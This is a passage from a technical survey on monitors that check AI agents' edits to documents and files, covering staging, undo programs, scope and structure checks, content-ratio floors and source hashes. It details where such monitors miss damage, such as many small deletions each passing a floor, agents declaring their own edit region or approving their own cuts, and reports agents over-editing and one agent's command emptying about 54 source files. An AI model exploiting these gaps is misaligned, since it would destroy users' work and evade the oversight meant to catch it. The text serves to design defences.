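Let M be the set of pairs (old, new) in which the edit preserves the meaning, and S the set of pairs that the check accepts. Pairs in S but not in M are misses, and pairs in M but not in S are false alarms. If a program can compute S but not M, the two sets differ, so the check must produce at least one miss or false alarm. A better check can reduce these errors but cannot eliminate them.

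The developer can choose whether a monitor errs by blocking acceptable edits or by allowing edits that change the meaning. A check that accepts only identical text never misses a change of meaning, but it blocks every rewording. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the intended one too, but forbids some acceptable runs. A check that only counts headings, citations and figures allows free rewording, but it would pass edit E, which changed "did not reduce" to "reduced".

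How closely a monitor's check can match what the user wants depends on the request. If a user asks for a new date on one line, the monitor can easily check that every other line is identical, which is what the user wants. There is no comparably exact condition for a request to "tighten section 6".

Someone also has to turn each request into a condition, and language models are not yet reliable at similar work. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which models translated plain language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Mistranslations are often grammatically valid, so a monitor would enforce the wrong condition without raising an error. These figures come from one planning benchmark, and conditions for edits may be easier or harder to translate.

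A monitor can also fail because it observes too little. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes each monitor by the part of the history that it sees. If an acceptable history and an unacceptable one look the same in that part, the monitor cannot reliably tell them apart. For example, a monitor that compares only files cannot distinguish edit D, the merger that the user asked for, from the same change made when the user wanted only a corrected date.

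In Chen and colleagues' example, an agent reads server logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and posts the summary to a team's chat channel. Each action is reasonable by itself, so a monitor can detect the leak only by considering the actions together. On 45 workflows that each contained a risk, defences modelled on existing tools intercepted 14 before the harmful effect occurred. Cordon, which examines the whole task before releasing its effects, intercepted all 45. Every workflow in this set was risky, so the test does not measure how common such cases are in ordinary use.

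### What staging adds

A blocking monitor has to decide before an edit takes effect, so it cannot check a postcondition on the original file. Staging solves this problem by applying the edit to a copy first. The monitor can then check the postcondition on the copy, as a precondition for replacing the original.

Staging also lets the monitor check several actions together. If it checks the headings only at the end of a batch, an agent can move a section by cutting and pasting without causing a false alarm. The monitor can also enforce the backup rule, because "every batch that contains a deletion also contains a backup" is a safety property of batches. For files, staging therefore lets a monitor enforce much of what edit automata enforce by holding actions back. It also avoids the problem of missing results, since an agent that works in the copy sees its changes there.

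Cordon, for example, keeps the agent's local changes in what Chen and colleagues call shadow state and places outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. At the end of the task, it either makes the local changes permanent and releases the approved messages, or discards both. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes a similar rule: changes become visible only if every required operation succeeds and every postcondition holds.

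The developer must decide how much work to put in one batch. In Cordon, a batch normally covers the whole task the user delegated. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) recommends a single phase of the agent's work, which is longer than one tool call and shorter than a long workflow. A bigger batch lets the monitor examine more of the history, but a failed check discards more work.

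Long batches also make conflicts more likely. If a colleague edits the original while the agent works on its copy, replacing the original would erase the colleague's changes. Atomix records what each batch has read and abandons the batch if an earlier batch has changed that material since then. This check protects only against changes made through Atomix, so a monitor for shared documents should also compare the original with its baseline just before replacing it.

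### Messages and changes on other people's systems

A monitor can test an edit on a copy of a file, but it cannot copy a recipient's inbox or another company's server to test an action there. It can only delay such an action and check the information available about it.

Atomix sorts actions by how far the system can control their effects. It holds some local changes until the batch passes. Other changes take effect immediately if a later action can reverse them, such as a hotel booking that the agent can cancel for a fee. Emails, money transfers and physical actions wait until the end. When an agent books a trip and sends a confirmation email, Atomix makes the reservations immediately but queues the email, and tells the agent that the email is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

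In a test with 500 invalid and 500 valid emails, Atomix sent all of the valid ones and none of the invalid ones. The guarantee holds only if someone has classified each tool correctly and every call passes through Atomix. Mohammadi and colleagues leave it to the developer to write a check that decides, before release, whether an email's content is acceptable. If that check passes a bad email, the system cannot recall it.

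Queuing also fails when the agent's next step depends on a real reply. An agent can draft the rest of a report while an email waits in the queue, but it cannot continue a negotiation until the other party answers.

Some deletions on other systems can be reversed, but only because the system's owner made that possible. Railway could add a delay to deletions made through its API because it controls the storage, but the agent's monitor could not have added one. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, notes that actions on outside systems often cannot be literally undone because the agent does not own those systems. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers provide any way to roll back changes.

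### How well agents can undo their own changes

Where staging is impractical, a monitor can still undo an edit that breaks an invariant. This gives less protection than staging, because another person or program may read the damaged version before the monitor restores the old one, and because the reversal can fail.

Reversing an edit often requires information that the edit destroyed. Suppose an agent replaces every "2025" in a report with "2026". Replacing every "2026" with "2025" restores the original only if the original contained no "2026".

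*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain et al., 2026) tested this problem on agents that modify their own scaffolds, including their settings, prompts, tools and files. For each change, the agent needed one program to record information beforehand and another to restore the earlier state. If a change raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds, for example, the first program has to record the 30. If no limit existed before, the undo program has to remove the setting instead. Because the correct undo depends on the starting state, *EvoUndo* ran each change and its undo program from many different starting states, and required success in at least 19 of 20 cases in each of two hidden sets.

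The model attempted each of 600 tasks once. In 478, the change improved what the agent could do, but 197 of those changes failed the undo test. Most of the 197 could be reversed. They failed mainly because the language for writing undo programs covered settings, prompts, tools and request routing but had no command for restoring a file. A search program with access to the earlier states found a working undo for 48 of the 197 in that language and for 191 in an extended version.

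The model was told roughly what had gone wrong and given up to four attempts to repair 197 failed undo programs. It repaired none in the original language, but 180 in the extended one. When the feedback specified exactly what the undo program had failed to restore, the model repaired 38 in the original language. So an agent's undo program can fail because the language lacks a necessary command or because the agent doesn't know what it missed.

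Testing an undo program from only a few starting states can also be misleading. Sah and colleagues tested undo programs on 300 new tasks. With two starting states, 16.8% of the programs that seemed to work failed the later hidden test. Sah and colleagues observed no such failures with 20 starting states, but the share of tasks with an accepted, working undo program fell from 49.7% to 35.0% because the stricter test also rejected programs that were good enough.

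Saving the affected state beforehand worked better than writing undo programs. When other changes had affected different parts of the scaffold, saved copies restored the earlier state in all 300 cases, compared with 243 for the undo programs. When other changes had affected the same part, saved copies succeeded in 159 cases and undo programs in 131. For a document, this favours saving the old version before each edit and restoring it as soon as a check fails, before anyone edits the same passage again.

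## Checks on structure and on where an edit may reach

Restoring an old version helps only if a check detects that the new one is damaged. Two kinds of check take little compute and require no understanding of the text. A structural check tests whether the document still has all its parts, and a scope check tests whether anything changed outside the place the user asked about.

### Parts, order and nesting

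To check structure, a monitor parses the old and new versions into trees of elements. The elements are headings, tables and links in a report, functions and classes in code, and tables and records in a database. Let E(d) be the set of elements in a document d, each with a kind and a name, such as "heading: Methods". An edit from d to d′ keeps the elements if E(d) ⊆ E(d′). It keeps the order if the old elements stay in the same sequence, and the nesting if each one still has the same parent. A new heading violates none of these conditions. If names repeat, as when two chapters each have a section called "Results", the monitor must also count them, because a set ignores duplicates.

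Many checks on structure are weaker, and the weakest only tests whether the file still parses. A configuration file in JSON, a common data format, fails if it lacks a closing bracket, but a file containing only an empty pair of brackets passes. Almost any text is valid Markdown, the format of many reports, so the test excludes practically nothing in that format.

A schema check goes further by testing whether a file has the parts required for its kind and whether each part has the right type. Suppose a schema requires a port number and allows an optional block of backup settings. If an agent deletes the backup block, the file still meets the schema, and only a comparison with the baseline reveals the deletion. The element check doesn't replace the schema check, though, since an edit can keep every element and still set the port number to the word "eighty".

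Comparing elements also requires matching them across versions. If an agent corrects the heading "Metods" to "Methods", a monitor that matches headings by name finds one heading missing and one new heading. Database records avoid this problem when they have permanent identifiers, which headings in plain text usually lack.

### What LLM-Wiki's validators check

Ming, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval as Reasoning*, describe LLM-Wiki, a system developed at WeChat in which a language model turns source documents into linked wiki pages. The model revises existing pages as new sources arrive, so each update can damage earlier work. Five fixed programs look for structural errors:

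- links to pages that do not exist, which a program finds by comparing the links with the files on disk
- pages that lack a required section, such as their facts or sources
- source references in the wrong format
- changes to pages that the system had not selected for the update
- differences between a folder's index and the files in it

The check for changes to unselected pages is a scope check on whole pages. For each source passage, the system selects at most five existing pages, then compares them with the pages the model changed.

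None of the five programs compares the old and new text of a page that the system selected. If the model rewrote a selected page containing eight facts and kept only three, the page would still pass as long as every heading was in place and every reference was well formed.

LLM-Wiki uses a language model to find claims that the cited source does not support and contradictions between pages. Across four wikis, these made up 8% to 20% of the errors that Ming and colleagues detected, while broken links alone made up 29% to 64%. The true share of content errors may be higher, because a program can find every broken link, while the system checks only a sample of pages for contradictions and the model may overlook some of them. Code repairs structural errors before an update enters the wiki, whereas some content errors remain in the wiki until a model makes periodic repairs.

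### Cassette-Editor's rulebook

A format with more internal structure gives a monitor more to check. *Cassette-Editor* (Zeng and Zhong, 2026) presents a video editor that a person and an AI agent share. A project consists of clips on parallel tracks. A title can be attached to a particular frame of a clip, and a dissolve blends two neighbouring clips. Shortening one clip moves all the later ones, so a small request can affect much of the project.

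The agent submits a patch, a group of changes that each create, update or delete one element. The editor first confirms that the agent has read the current version of the project. It then applies the patch to a copy, works out the consequences, such as moving later clips and their titles, and checks the result against a rulebook. If no blocking violation remains, the changes take effect as a single step that the user can undo. Otherwise the project stays as it was, and the agent receives a diagnosis that names the faulty element and often suggests repairs.

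The rulebook has 110 rules, of which 87 define errors and 23 define warnings. One rule forbids a clip from using footage beyond the end of its source file, and another allows only one transition at each cut. The editor rejects a patch that breaks any of 65 error rules and always repairs violations of another ten. For 11 more, it repairs a violation that arose as a side effect but rejects one that the patch wrote directly. The editor applies the last error rule differently to people and agents.

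Seven of the rejecting rules concern the agent's authority. They restrict the agent to the media and the part of the project that its current run covers, and they let a user protect a shot from the agent. The agent's permissions come from its authenticated run, so it cannot grant itself access through a patch.

Zeng and Zhong tested the editor on two interview films with GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model. They wrote 31 requests and ran each three times. The editor rejected one patch in these 93 trials. The request was to drop a title card and the aerial shot behind it and go straight to the interviewer's last question. The agent's patch would have attached the background music to a point one frame before the question began. The diagnosis identified the music's placement as the problem and suggested attaching it to the preceding answer, which plays at that frame. The agent changed only that part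 of its patch, and the trial succeeded.

If the patch had not placed the music itself, the editor would have removed it and reported the removal. An automatic repair can therefore also delete content, and the user then depends on somebody reading the report.

The editor also skips changes it cannot interpret and commits the rest. To split a clip, for example, a patch shortens the original and creates a second clip from the remainder. If the editor cannot interpret the second change, it commits only the shortening, and the remainder disappears from the timeline. In seven of 1,927 editing trials, the editor committed a patch with a change left out. All seven trials eventually succeeded, five of them after the agent wrote another patch.

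The full system succeeded in 92 of the 93 trials, compared with 48 for a version with basic tools. Another test used requests close to the limits of what the format allows, such as a title with a character that its font lacks. The full system succeeded in 46 of 48 trials, and a version without 36 of the rules succeeded in 10. That version also lacked the rules' descriptions in the prompt and the automatic font repairs. The violations in this test only produce warnings, so the result provides little evidence about the value of blocking.

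The experiment also does not measure protection against destructive edits, because the scoring ignored unrequested changes elsewhere in the project. But it does indicate how much a structural check can miss. Across all versions of the system in the main experiment, 61 trials committed an edit and still failed, and in 57 of those the finished project satisfied the full rulebook.

### Keeping everything else identical

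A scope check tests whether an edit left the text outside the requested region unchanged. The baseline is d = p·r·s, where r is the region, p is the text before it and s is the text after it. The edited document d′ passes if it has the form p·r′·s, where r′ can be any text, including the empty string. A program can check this by confirming that d′ begins with p, ends with s and is at least as long as p and s together.

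This is a frame condition in its strictest form. Logicians call the difficulty of stating such conditions the frame problem, and Borgida and colleagues addressed it for procedures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes it as the challenge of representing an action's effects without also listing a large number of obvious non-effects. A logical description of correcting a date would have to state separately that each heading, citation and figure stays the same. Anyone who added a heading would have to add a clause about it.

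Some specification languages name what may change and require everything else to stay the same, which avoids a long list of things that must not change. In the Java Modeling Language (JML), each routine can have an "assignable" clause that does this. Lehner and Müller (2010), in *Efficient Runtime Assertion Checking of Assignable Clauses with Datagroups*, observed that runtime tools checked invariants, preconditions and postconditions but mostly ignored assignable clauses. These clauses restrict every write a routine makes, so their checker tests each write before it happens. A monitor that stages edits has an easier task because it holds both versions of the document and can compare them once at the end.

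JML works out the permitted region before the routine starts, and a monitor for agents should do the same. If an agent permitted to edit only section 6 deletes the heading of section 7, the text of section 7 becomes part of section 6. A monitor that looked up the boundaries of section 6 only after the edit would then permit changes to that text.

Except for newly created objects, JML lets a routine change a location only if the routine's own clause allows it and its caller was also allowed to change it. By the same rule, if an agent with permission to edit only section 6 passes the work to a second agent, the second agent may edit only that section, even if it declares the whole report as its region.

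A monitor can also enforce the condition directly by taking r′ from the agent's output and inserting it between the old p and s, which discards any other changes the agent made. The method in *SkillScriptBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models revise packages of scripts, replaces only selected spans and accepts the result if it passes syntax and interface checks. *PatchWrite* (2026) applies small edits to manuscripts and rolls them back if the document no longer compiles.

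### Results on the five test edits

For edits A, B and C, the region is the line with the date. For D it is sections 4 and 5, and for E it is section 6.

| Edit | Still parses | Elements kept | Unchanged outside region |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: corrects the date | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B: also drops section 7 | Pass (miss) | Fail | Fail |
| C: also turns 200 into 800 | Pass (miss) | Pass (miss) | Fail |
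| D: merges sections 4 and 5 | Pass | Fail (false alarm) | Pass |
| E: reverses a claim in section 6 | Pass (miss) | Pass (miss) | Pass (miss) |

The element check flags D because a heading is missing, although the user asked for the merger. The monitor can avoid this false alarm by treating the request as permission, but the permission has to specify the headings, because a rule that allowed the loss of any one heading would also pass an edit that left sections 4 and 5 unchanged and deleted section 7.

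The scope check detects the wrong digit in C without having to recognize figures, because that line should not have changed at all. It also detects everything outside the region that an element check would. The element check is still useful inside the region, for example if an agent asked to tighten section 6 deletes a table there. Neither check detects E, which changes only words inside the region and keeps every element.

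### Who declares the region

The user knows best what an edit may affect, and can select a passage or lock the parts to protect. But most requests are just a sentence, so something else has to translate them into a region or supply a default. *OpenJML* (2014), which describes a verification tool for Java, gives JML's default for most routines, which allows a routine without an assignable clause to modify anything. A scope check that used this default would pass every edit.

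Sometimes the desired result implies which region an edit may change. *AutoFrame* (2018) reports an informal review of public JML code, in which the attributes that a routine could modify also appeared in its postcondition. A statement of what should be true afterwards thus tends to mention whatever may change, but it can also mention other things. A reference to an attribute's old value does not permit a change to that attribute. Similarly, the request "make the total in the summary match the ledger" permits a change to the summary but not to the ledger. If a monitor treated both as editable, the agent could satisfy the request by altering the ledger.

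A separate model can also declare the regions before the work starts. In *PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a planning agent lists which parts of a shared data structure each worker agent may read and change. A fixed program then applies every proposed change to a temporary copy and checks it against these lists, the schema and any further invariants. Workers may add and replace data but, by default, not remove it. This leaves a gap, because a worker can still replace a long text with a short one.

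The researchers injected 200 unauthorised writes into PatchBoard and into two simpler systems with shared storage. PatchBoard accepted none, while the simpler systems accepted 52% and 68%. But PatchBoard accepted 43% of 200 injected false claims, which, like edit E, were well formed. The protection also depends on the planning agent. Zhang and colleagues warn that too permissive a schema weakens the separation between workers, and too sparse a schema can block useful work.

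The agent making the edit is poorly suited to declare the region, because it can declare one that covers any change it plans to make. Asking it afterwards which changes were necessary does not work well either. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) found in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* that agents reviewing their own patches identified only 36% of the unneeded code, and that about a third of the code they flagged was needed.

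### Necessary changes outside the region

Goel and colleagues analysed 7,660 successful runs by 18 models on two sets of programming tasks. They reverted each block of changed lines separately, reran the tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, and 89% of the unneeded blocks changed how the program behaved. These figures are upper limits, because tests don't cover everything a developer wants. By the same measure, about 14% of the code blocks in human developers' patches were unneeded.

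Agents changed more than twice as many lines as the developers, but most of the extra edits on these tasks added tests (61%) or documentation (13%). More than four-fifths of the agents' patches edited a test file. A scope check that permitted changes only to the faulty source file would therefore flag most successful patches, often because of tests a reviewer would welcome. On the other tasks, which involved building larger features, 58% of the extra edits were code.

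One solution is to extend the region to whatever the requested change depends on. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), for example, does not label edits as extra if they are to imports, helper functions or type definitions that the target function uses. A program can often find these dependencies by analysing the code.

Dependencies in prose are harder to find. If someone corrects the number of participants in a study from 2,000 to 20, a later sentence that calls the sample large also has to change. *EditPropBench* (2026) tests whether models make such follow-up changes in scientific manuscripts. The best system scored 0.705 out of 1 on cases where the dependence was implicit or freely worded. A strict scope check would lower that score further by blocking correct follow-up changes. A monitor could instead hold any change outside the region for the user to approve.

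### Splitting, merging and reordering

Moving a section looks like a deletion in one place and an insertion in another. If the request allows reordering, the monitor can drop the condition on order and require every paragraph to occur exactly as often as before. This works for pure moves. It also works for splitting a document into several files, as in the ledger task that Laban and colleagues used, as long as the monitor counts across all the new files and the agent copies the entries unchanged.

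Some splits must also preserve properties that no single part contains. When an agent splits a video clip whose speed changes halfway through, both new clips need the right stretch of footage, and the visual effects must continue across the cut. Zeng and Zhong point out that two clips with the wrong footage or restarted effects would still be structurally valid. Cassette-Editor can derive the correct settings from the original clip and records that the two clips came from one. A monitor for plain text has no such record unless the agent's tools provide one.

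Merging is even harder to check if it involves cutting repetition, as in edit D, because the monitor can no longer require every paragraph to be kept. It would need to establish that each deleted passage repeats one that remains, and if the passages are worded differently, it would have to judge whether they mean the same thing.

Restructuring also affects references from elsewhere in the document. *LEDGER* (2026), which describes a system for editing long documents, tests whether a reference such as "see Section 4" still leads to an existing section. When edit D merges sections 4 and 5, the old section 7 becomes section 6, and the old section 8 becomes section 7. A reference to section 7 in the introduction still passes this test but now leads to the wrong section. If the agent corrects the number, the scope check flags the correction because the introduction is outside the region. A more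 precise invariant would follow each reference in both versions and require it to lead to the same section. The monitor could then allow the new numbers and still reject every other change to the introduction.

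## Checks on how much content may change

A request like "improve this report" covers the whole document, so no text lies outside the region for a scope check to protect. A monitor can still measure how much content is left after the edit. The content ratio is the document's size after the edit divided by its size before:

r = size(d′) / size(d)

*Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), which compares ways of rewriting web pages for AI search engines, calculates this ratio from word counts. A ratio of 1 means the length stayed the same, and a lower ratio means the text shrank. A monitor allows a band of ratios and flags any edit outside it. The lower limit, or floor, guards against deletion, and the upper limit, or ceiling, guards against bloat.

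A monitor can count words or tokens in prose, rows in a table, or elements such as functions in code, and the choice of unit affects which losses it detects. If an agent empties the description column of a ledger, the row ratio is still 1, although half the words may be gone. If the agent deletes 30 of 100 rows and writes longer descriptions in the others, the word ratio may still be 1.

### Context collapse

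The clearest example of a loss that a floor would catch comes from an agent that keeps notes for itself. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a language model stores strategies and code from past tasks and keeps rewriting the whole collection. The test used AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps such as email. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote them as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any notes.

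The researchers call this context collapse. The ratio for that step is 122 / 18,282, or about 0.007, so even a floor of 0.1 would have stopped it and let the monitor restore the longer notes. The figures come from a single case study, but others have seen the same tendency. *APRES* (2026), a system for revising scientific papers, has its model write search-and-replace edits because a model that rewrote the whole paper tended to shorten it drastically.

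Zhang, Hu and colleagues also solved the problem by changing the edit format. Their system, ACE, stores the notes as separate entries with identifiers. The model writes only a few new entries at a time, and an ordinary program merges them into the collection, so the model no longer has to rewrite the old notes to keep them.

Notes that never shrink can also do harm. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) followed an ACE agent that could only add entries while it learned to label financial documents. Its accuracy peaked at 56.95% after 150 steps and fell to 6.85% after 1,000, when the notes had reached 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens. A floor would never have been triggered, and a ceiling on each step would have helped little, because adding one entry to several hundred changes the ratio by less than 1%. Only a limit on the total size would have stopped the growth.

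A large cut can improve an agent's notes. In one AppWorld test in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026), a model scored 78.4 without notes, 46.6 with a long set of them, and 84.9 with a selection that contained 31% of the tokens. A floor of 0.8 would block an agent from replacing the full notes with that selection.

### Choosing the band

The right band depends on which errors the developer expects. *POaaS* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tidies users' prompts before a small language model answers them. It can correct typing errors, rephrase the prompt and add up to three facts, so the obvious risk is a bloated prompt. The system rejects a final prompt with more than 2.4 times as many characters as the original, and any single rewrite with more than twice as many.

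POaaS limits losses indirectly. It scores how far a rewrite's wording differs from the original and rejects rewrites that differ too much, but it sets no minimum for how much of the prompt must remain. It also adds a penalty if fewer than 80% of the prompt's numbers, quotations, links and names survive. A well-formed prompt cut to half its length would normally differ too much to pass.

The width of the band matters as much as its position. *Expert Preference-based Evaluation of Automated Related Work Generation* (2025) compared the length of literature reviews written by OpenAI's o3-mini with the length of the reviews in the original papers. The check provided little information at either extreme, because very few reviews passed with a narrow tolerance and most passed with a wide one. The researchers settled on 25% either way. They used the band for scoring, but a monitor that blocks edits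 also needs a suitable width.

Ratios are erratic for small documents, where deleting one row of four already lowers the ratio to 0.75. *Import safeguards*, from Okta, which manages employees' accounts and logins, describes a check that stops an import of user data if it would remove more than 20% of an application's users, equivalent to a floor of 0.8. To avoid the problem with small numbers, the check applies only to applications with more than 100 users. For roles and licences, an administrator can choose an absolute limit instead, set at 100 users by default.

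TensorFlow's data-validation library, which checks datasets for machine learning, lets developers set a minimum and maximum number of examples, both as fixed counts and as ratios to the number in the previous dataset. The fixed minimum is important because the ratio check applies only if the new dataset contains at least one example, so an empty dataset would not trigger it.

### One ratio for each section

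The table applies a floor of 0.8 to the five test edits, first to the whole report and then to each section separately.

| Edit | Words after | Ratio for the whole report | Lowest ratio for any section |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: corrects the date | 4,000 | 1.00, pass | 1.00, pass |
| B: also drops section 7 | 3,600 | 0.90, pass (miss) | 0, fail |
| C: also turns 200 into 800 | 4,000 | 1.00, pass (miss) | 1.00, pass (miss) |
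| D: merges sections 4 and 5 | 3,100 | 0.775, fail (false alarm) | 0, fail (false alarm) |
| E: reverses a claim in section 6 | about 4,000 | 1.00, pass (miss) | about 1.00, pass (miss) |

When applied to the whole report, the check gets both B and D wrong, and no other floor would get both right. Blocking B requires a floor above 0.90, but allowing D requires one no higher than 0.775. Counting citations instead of words doesn't help with B, since 27 of 30 is also 0.90.

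B passes because the ratio for the whole document, r, is an average over its sections. If section i held a share wᵢ of the old text and has ratio rᵢ, then r = Σ wᵢrᵢ, as long as the edit adds no new sections. Section 7 held 10% of the words, so losing all of it lowers r by only 0.10. With a floor of 0.8, an agent could delete any section that makes up less than a fifth of the report, or a longer one if it also added text elsewhere.

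Measuring each section separately catches B, but it still flags D because one of the two merged sections disappears. Treating sections 4 and 5 as a single unit also flags D. If they had 1,500 words between them, 600 are left, and the ratio is 0.40. The monitor has to exempt those two sections because the user asked for the merger, just as the element check had to allow for the missing heading.

The same averaging can hide damage across a folder of files. In *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, _Z11, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity, reported that an agent ran a command meant to read each file, transform the text and write it back. The command opened each file for writing, which emptied it, before trying to read it. It damaged about 54 source files, reducing many to a single line break, and the project lost roughly 6,000 lines. A forum representative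 could not reproduce the fault.

If the project had 60,000 lines in total, its overall ratio would still have been 0.90, even though the ratio for each emptied file would have been close to zero. The project had built successfully only before the command ran, so that result did not apply to the damaged files. The user asked for a safeguard that stops the agent when many files suddenly shrink.

A monitor should measure the baseline itself instead of relying on the model to predict a file's length. Roo Code, a coding agent, once used a file's predicted length to help detect incomplete writes. It later removed the line count from its file-writing tool's inputs, partly to avoid errors from incorrect counts (Roo Code, 2025). Even an accurate prediction can miss a deletion. If the model mistakenly omits section 7 of a report, it will predict the length of the report without that section, and the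 prediction will match the shortened file.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose a monitor requires each edit to keep at least 80% of the text, and an agent makes twenty edits that each keep 95%. Every edit passes, but the report ends up at 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of its original length. A report of 4,000 words would shrink to about 1,430. Four edits that each keep exactly 80% would also pass, and they would leave only 41%.

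Raising the floor is a poor solution. To guarantee that 80% of the text survives twenty edits, the monitor would have to require each edit to keep at least 0.8^(1/20), or 98.9%, of the text. It would then flag any edit that cut more than about 44 words from the 4,000-word report, and ordinary tightening often cuts more than that.

Real losses are less regular than this calculation assumes. In Laban and colleagues' 100-edit series, edits 10 to 50 caused two to three times as much loss as edits 50 to 100. Slow drift is the smaller problem, since most of the damage in their main experiment came from a few large drops, but a monitor that compares each version only with the previous one cannot detect it.

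*ConserveEdit* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in image editing and calls it goalpost drift. If a program compares each new image only with the current one, every accepted change becomes part of the standard for the next, so a face can turn into a different one through a series of small steps. The paper shows that the total change can grow in proportion to the number of steps. If the program instead compares protected content with the original image, the change stays below a fixed limit however many steps there are. ConserveEdit still uses the current image to judge whether a step has made progress on the request.

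### Which version to compare with

A monitor can limit drift by keeping the original as a fixed baseline, setting a budget for total deletions in a session, or changing the baseline only when a person approves a new one. The table compares these methods with a check against the previous version. The ratio checks use a floor of 0.8, the budget allows 800 deleted words, and each case starts from the 4,000-word report.

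| What happens | Previous version | Fixed baseline | Deletion budget | Approved baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty edits each keep 95% | Never stops | Stops the fifth | Stops the fifth | Stops the fifth |
| The user adds 2,000 words and approves the result, then the agent deletes 2,500 | Stops it (0.58) | Misses it (0.875) | Stops it | Stops it (0.58) |
| The user approves edit D, then the agent cuts 20 needless words | Allows it | False alarm (0.77) | False alarm (920 words) | Allows it |
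| The agent moves a 1,000-word section in one edit | Allows it | Allows it | False alarm | Allows it |

A fixed baseline becomes less suitable as the document legitimately changes. Once the user accepts edit D, the report stays below the floor, and the monitor flags every later edit that doesn't restore at least 100 words. Growth also causes the monitor to miss deletions, because new text offsets the deleted text in the total word count.

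A deletion budget avoids that weakness by counting what each edit removes, regardless of what it adds. But every rewording deletes some words, so a long session of careful revision will eventually use up any budget. Moving text also causes false alarms unless the monitor recognises that the deleted text has reappeared elsewhere.

Some systems in which agents improve their own instructions already limit edits, but only within a single step. *SkillOpt* (2026) limits the number of edits per step because an unlimited rewrite can erase useful rules. *DUET* (2026) lowers its limit from four edits to two over time. For prompts, it counts each unbroken block of changed text as one edit, so deleting all of section 7 is a single edit, and edit B, including its corrected date, stays within the limit of two. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) limits only the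 number of lines added, so deletions are unlimited. Such limits can restrain bloat or erratic changes, but protecting content requires a limit on the number of words deleted.

An approved baseline does best in the table, but it requires a person's attention and fails if approval becomes automatic. If twenty edits each keep 95% of the content, the monitor flags the fifth, tenth, fifteenth and twentieth. A user who approves all four is left with 36% of the original content, the same as with no protection against drift. In ConserveEdit, the program can relax a limit only through an explicit revision that it records. A document monitor needs a similar record, and the agent must not be able to approve its own cuts.

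An administrator, 9up76, was removing 140 departing staff when Okta's import safeguard stopped an import that would have deleted 120 of 173 application assignments, or 69.4% (*high user amount offboarding help*). The deletions were intended, so this was a false alarm. The reply on Okta's forum recommended temporarily switching off the safeguard and halting other automatic imports while it was off. Okta's *Resolve import safeguard warnings on the Import Monitoring dashboard* describes a narrower option, in which the administrator reviews the warning and either resumes the imports or cancels the affected one. Approving one reviewed change is safer than turning off the check, which leaves every other change unguarded too.

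A monitor can also use two baselines. *SkillEvo* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the reference files of customer-service agents at Tencent Cloud, although it compares facts rather than size. Comparing a file with the original detects facts lost over many rounds, and comparing it with the previous version detects errors from the latest round. Using the original alone would not show which round caused the damage. For a content ratio, the natural baselines are the previous version and the last version a person approved.

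### What a ratio cannot detect

A size check misses damage that leaves the size unchanged, whichever baseline it uses. If edit B had replaced section 7 with 400 words of generalities, the ratio would be 1 for both the section and the report. Edits C and E pass for the same reason, and this kind of corruption makes up most of the loss in some of the stronger models. Replacing "may" with "is" changes a claim's certainty but not the word count. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that models distort how certain a claim is when they rewrite it, and that the distortion grows over five rewrites as the model works from its own output.

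The agents' notes can deteriorate in this way too. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 puzzles that it could solve without notes. When the model updated its notes after every puzzle, with access to the correct solutions, its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round. When it wrote notes on all the puzzles together, its accuracy stayed at 100%. The researchers attribute such failures mainly to distortion, such as overly broad rules or lessons merged from unrelated tasks. A minimum-size check would not detect either error.

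Edits with similar ratios can also lose very different amounts of useful content. Agents often shorten their working context when it grows too long. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on one set of tests, programs that shortened it by rewriting it kept only 17% of the user's constraints on average. On a set of coding tasks, replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as having a model summarise them, and cost less. The paper suggests that constraints disappear because of the rewriting, not the shortening itself.

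The content ratio is therefore best used to detect large losses. It takes almost no time to compute and requires neither a language model nor knowledge of the request. A developer could have the monitor block edits with a ratio below 0.5 and ask the user about other edits below 0.8. DUET handles its edit limit in a similar way. It requests a smaller revision when a change is somewhat over the limit and rejects the change only if it is still more than twice the limit. With these two thresholds, the monitor would ask the user about edit D instead of refusing it, but would still block the rewrite that reduced 18,282 tokens to 122.

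## Checks on citations, figures and claims

Edit C changes one digit and leaves the report the same length, so a size check cannot detect it. To find out whether 800 is right, a monitor has to compare it with something outside the edited text, such as the data behind it. Source integrity means that a text still agrees with its sources after an edit. It has three layers:

- **Unchanged sources.** The source files, such as data tables and experiment logs, are the same byte for byte as before the edit.
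- **Attested citations and numbers.** Every citation and number in the edited text appears in a register, which is a list of the references and values that the text may use.
- **Supported claims.** Every claim still matches what its source supports.

A program can check the source files and the register exactly, but no fixed rule can reliably check a claim against its source, because that requires interpreting both.

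### Keeping the sources unchanged

The simplest protection is to store the source files where the agent can read them but not write to them. If the agent needs write access to their folder, the monitor can use hashes instead. A hash is a short string computed from all the bytes of a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. The monitor computes the hashes before the agent starts, keeps them out of the agent's reach, and computes them again after each edit.

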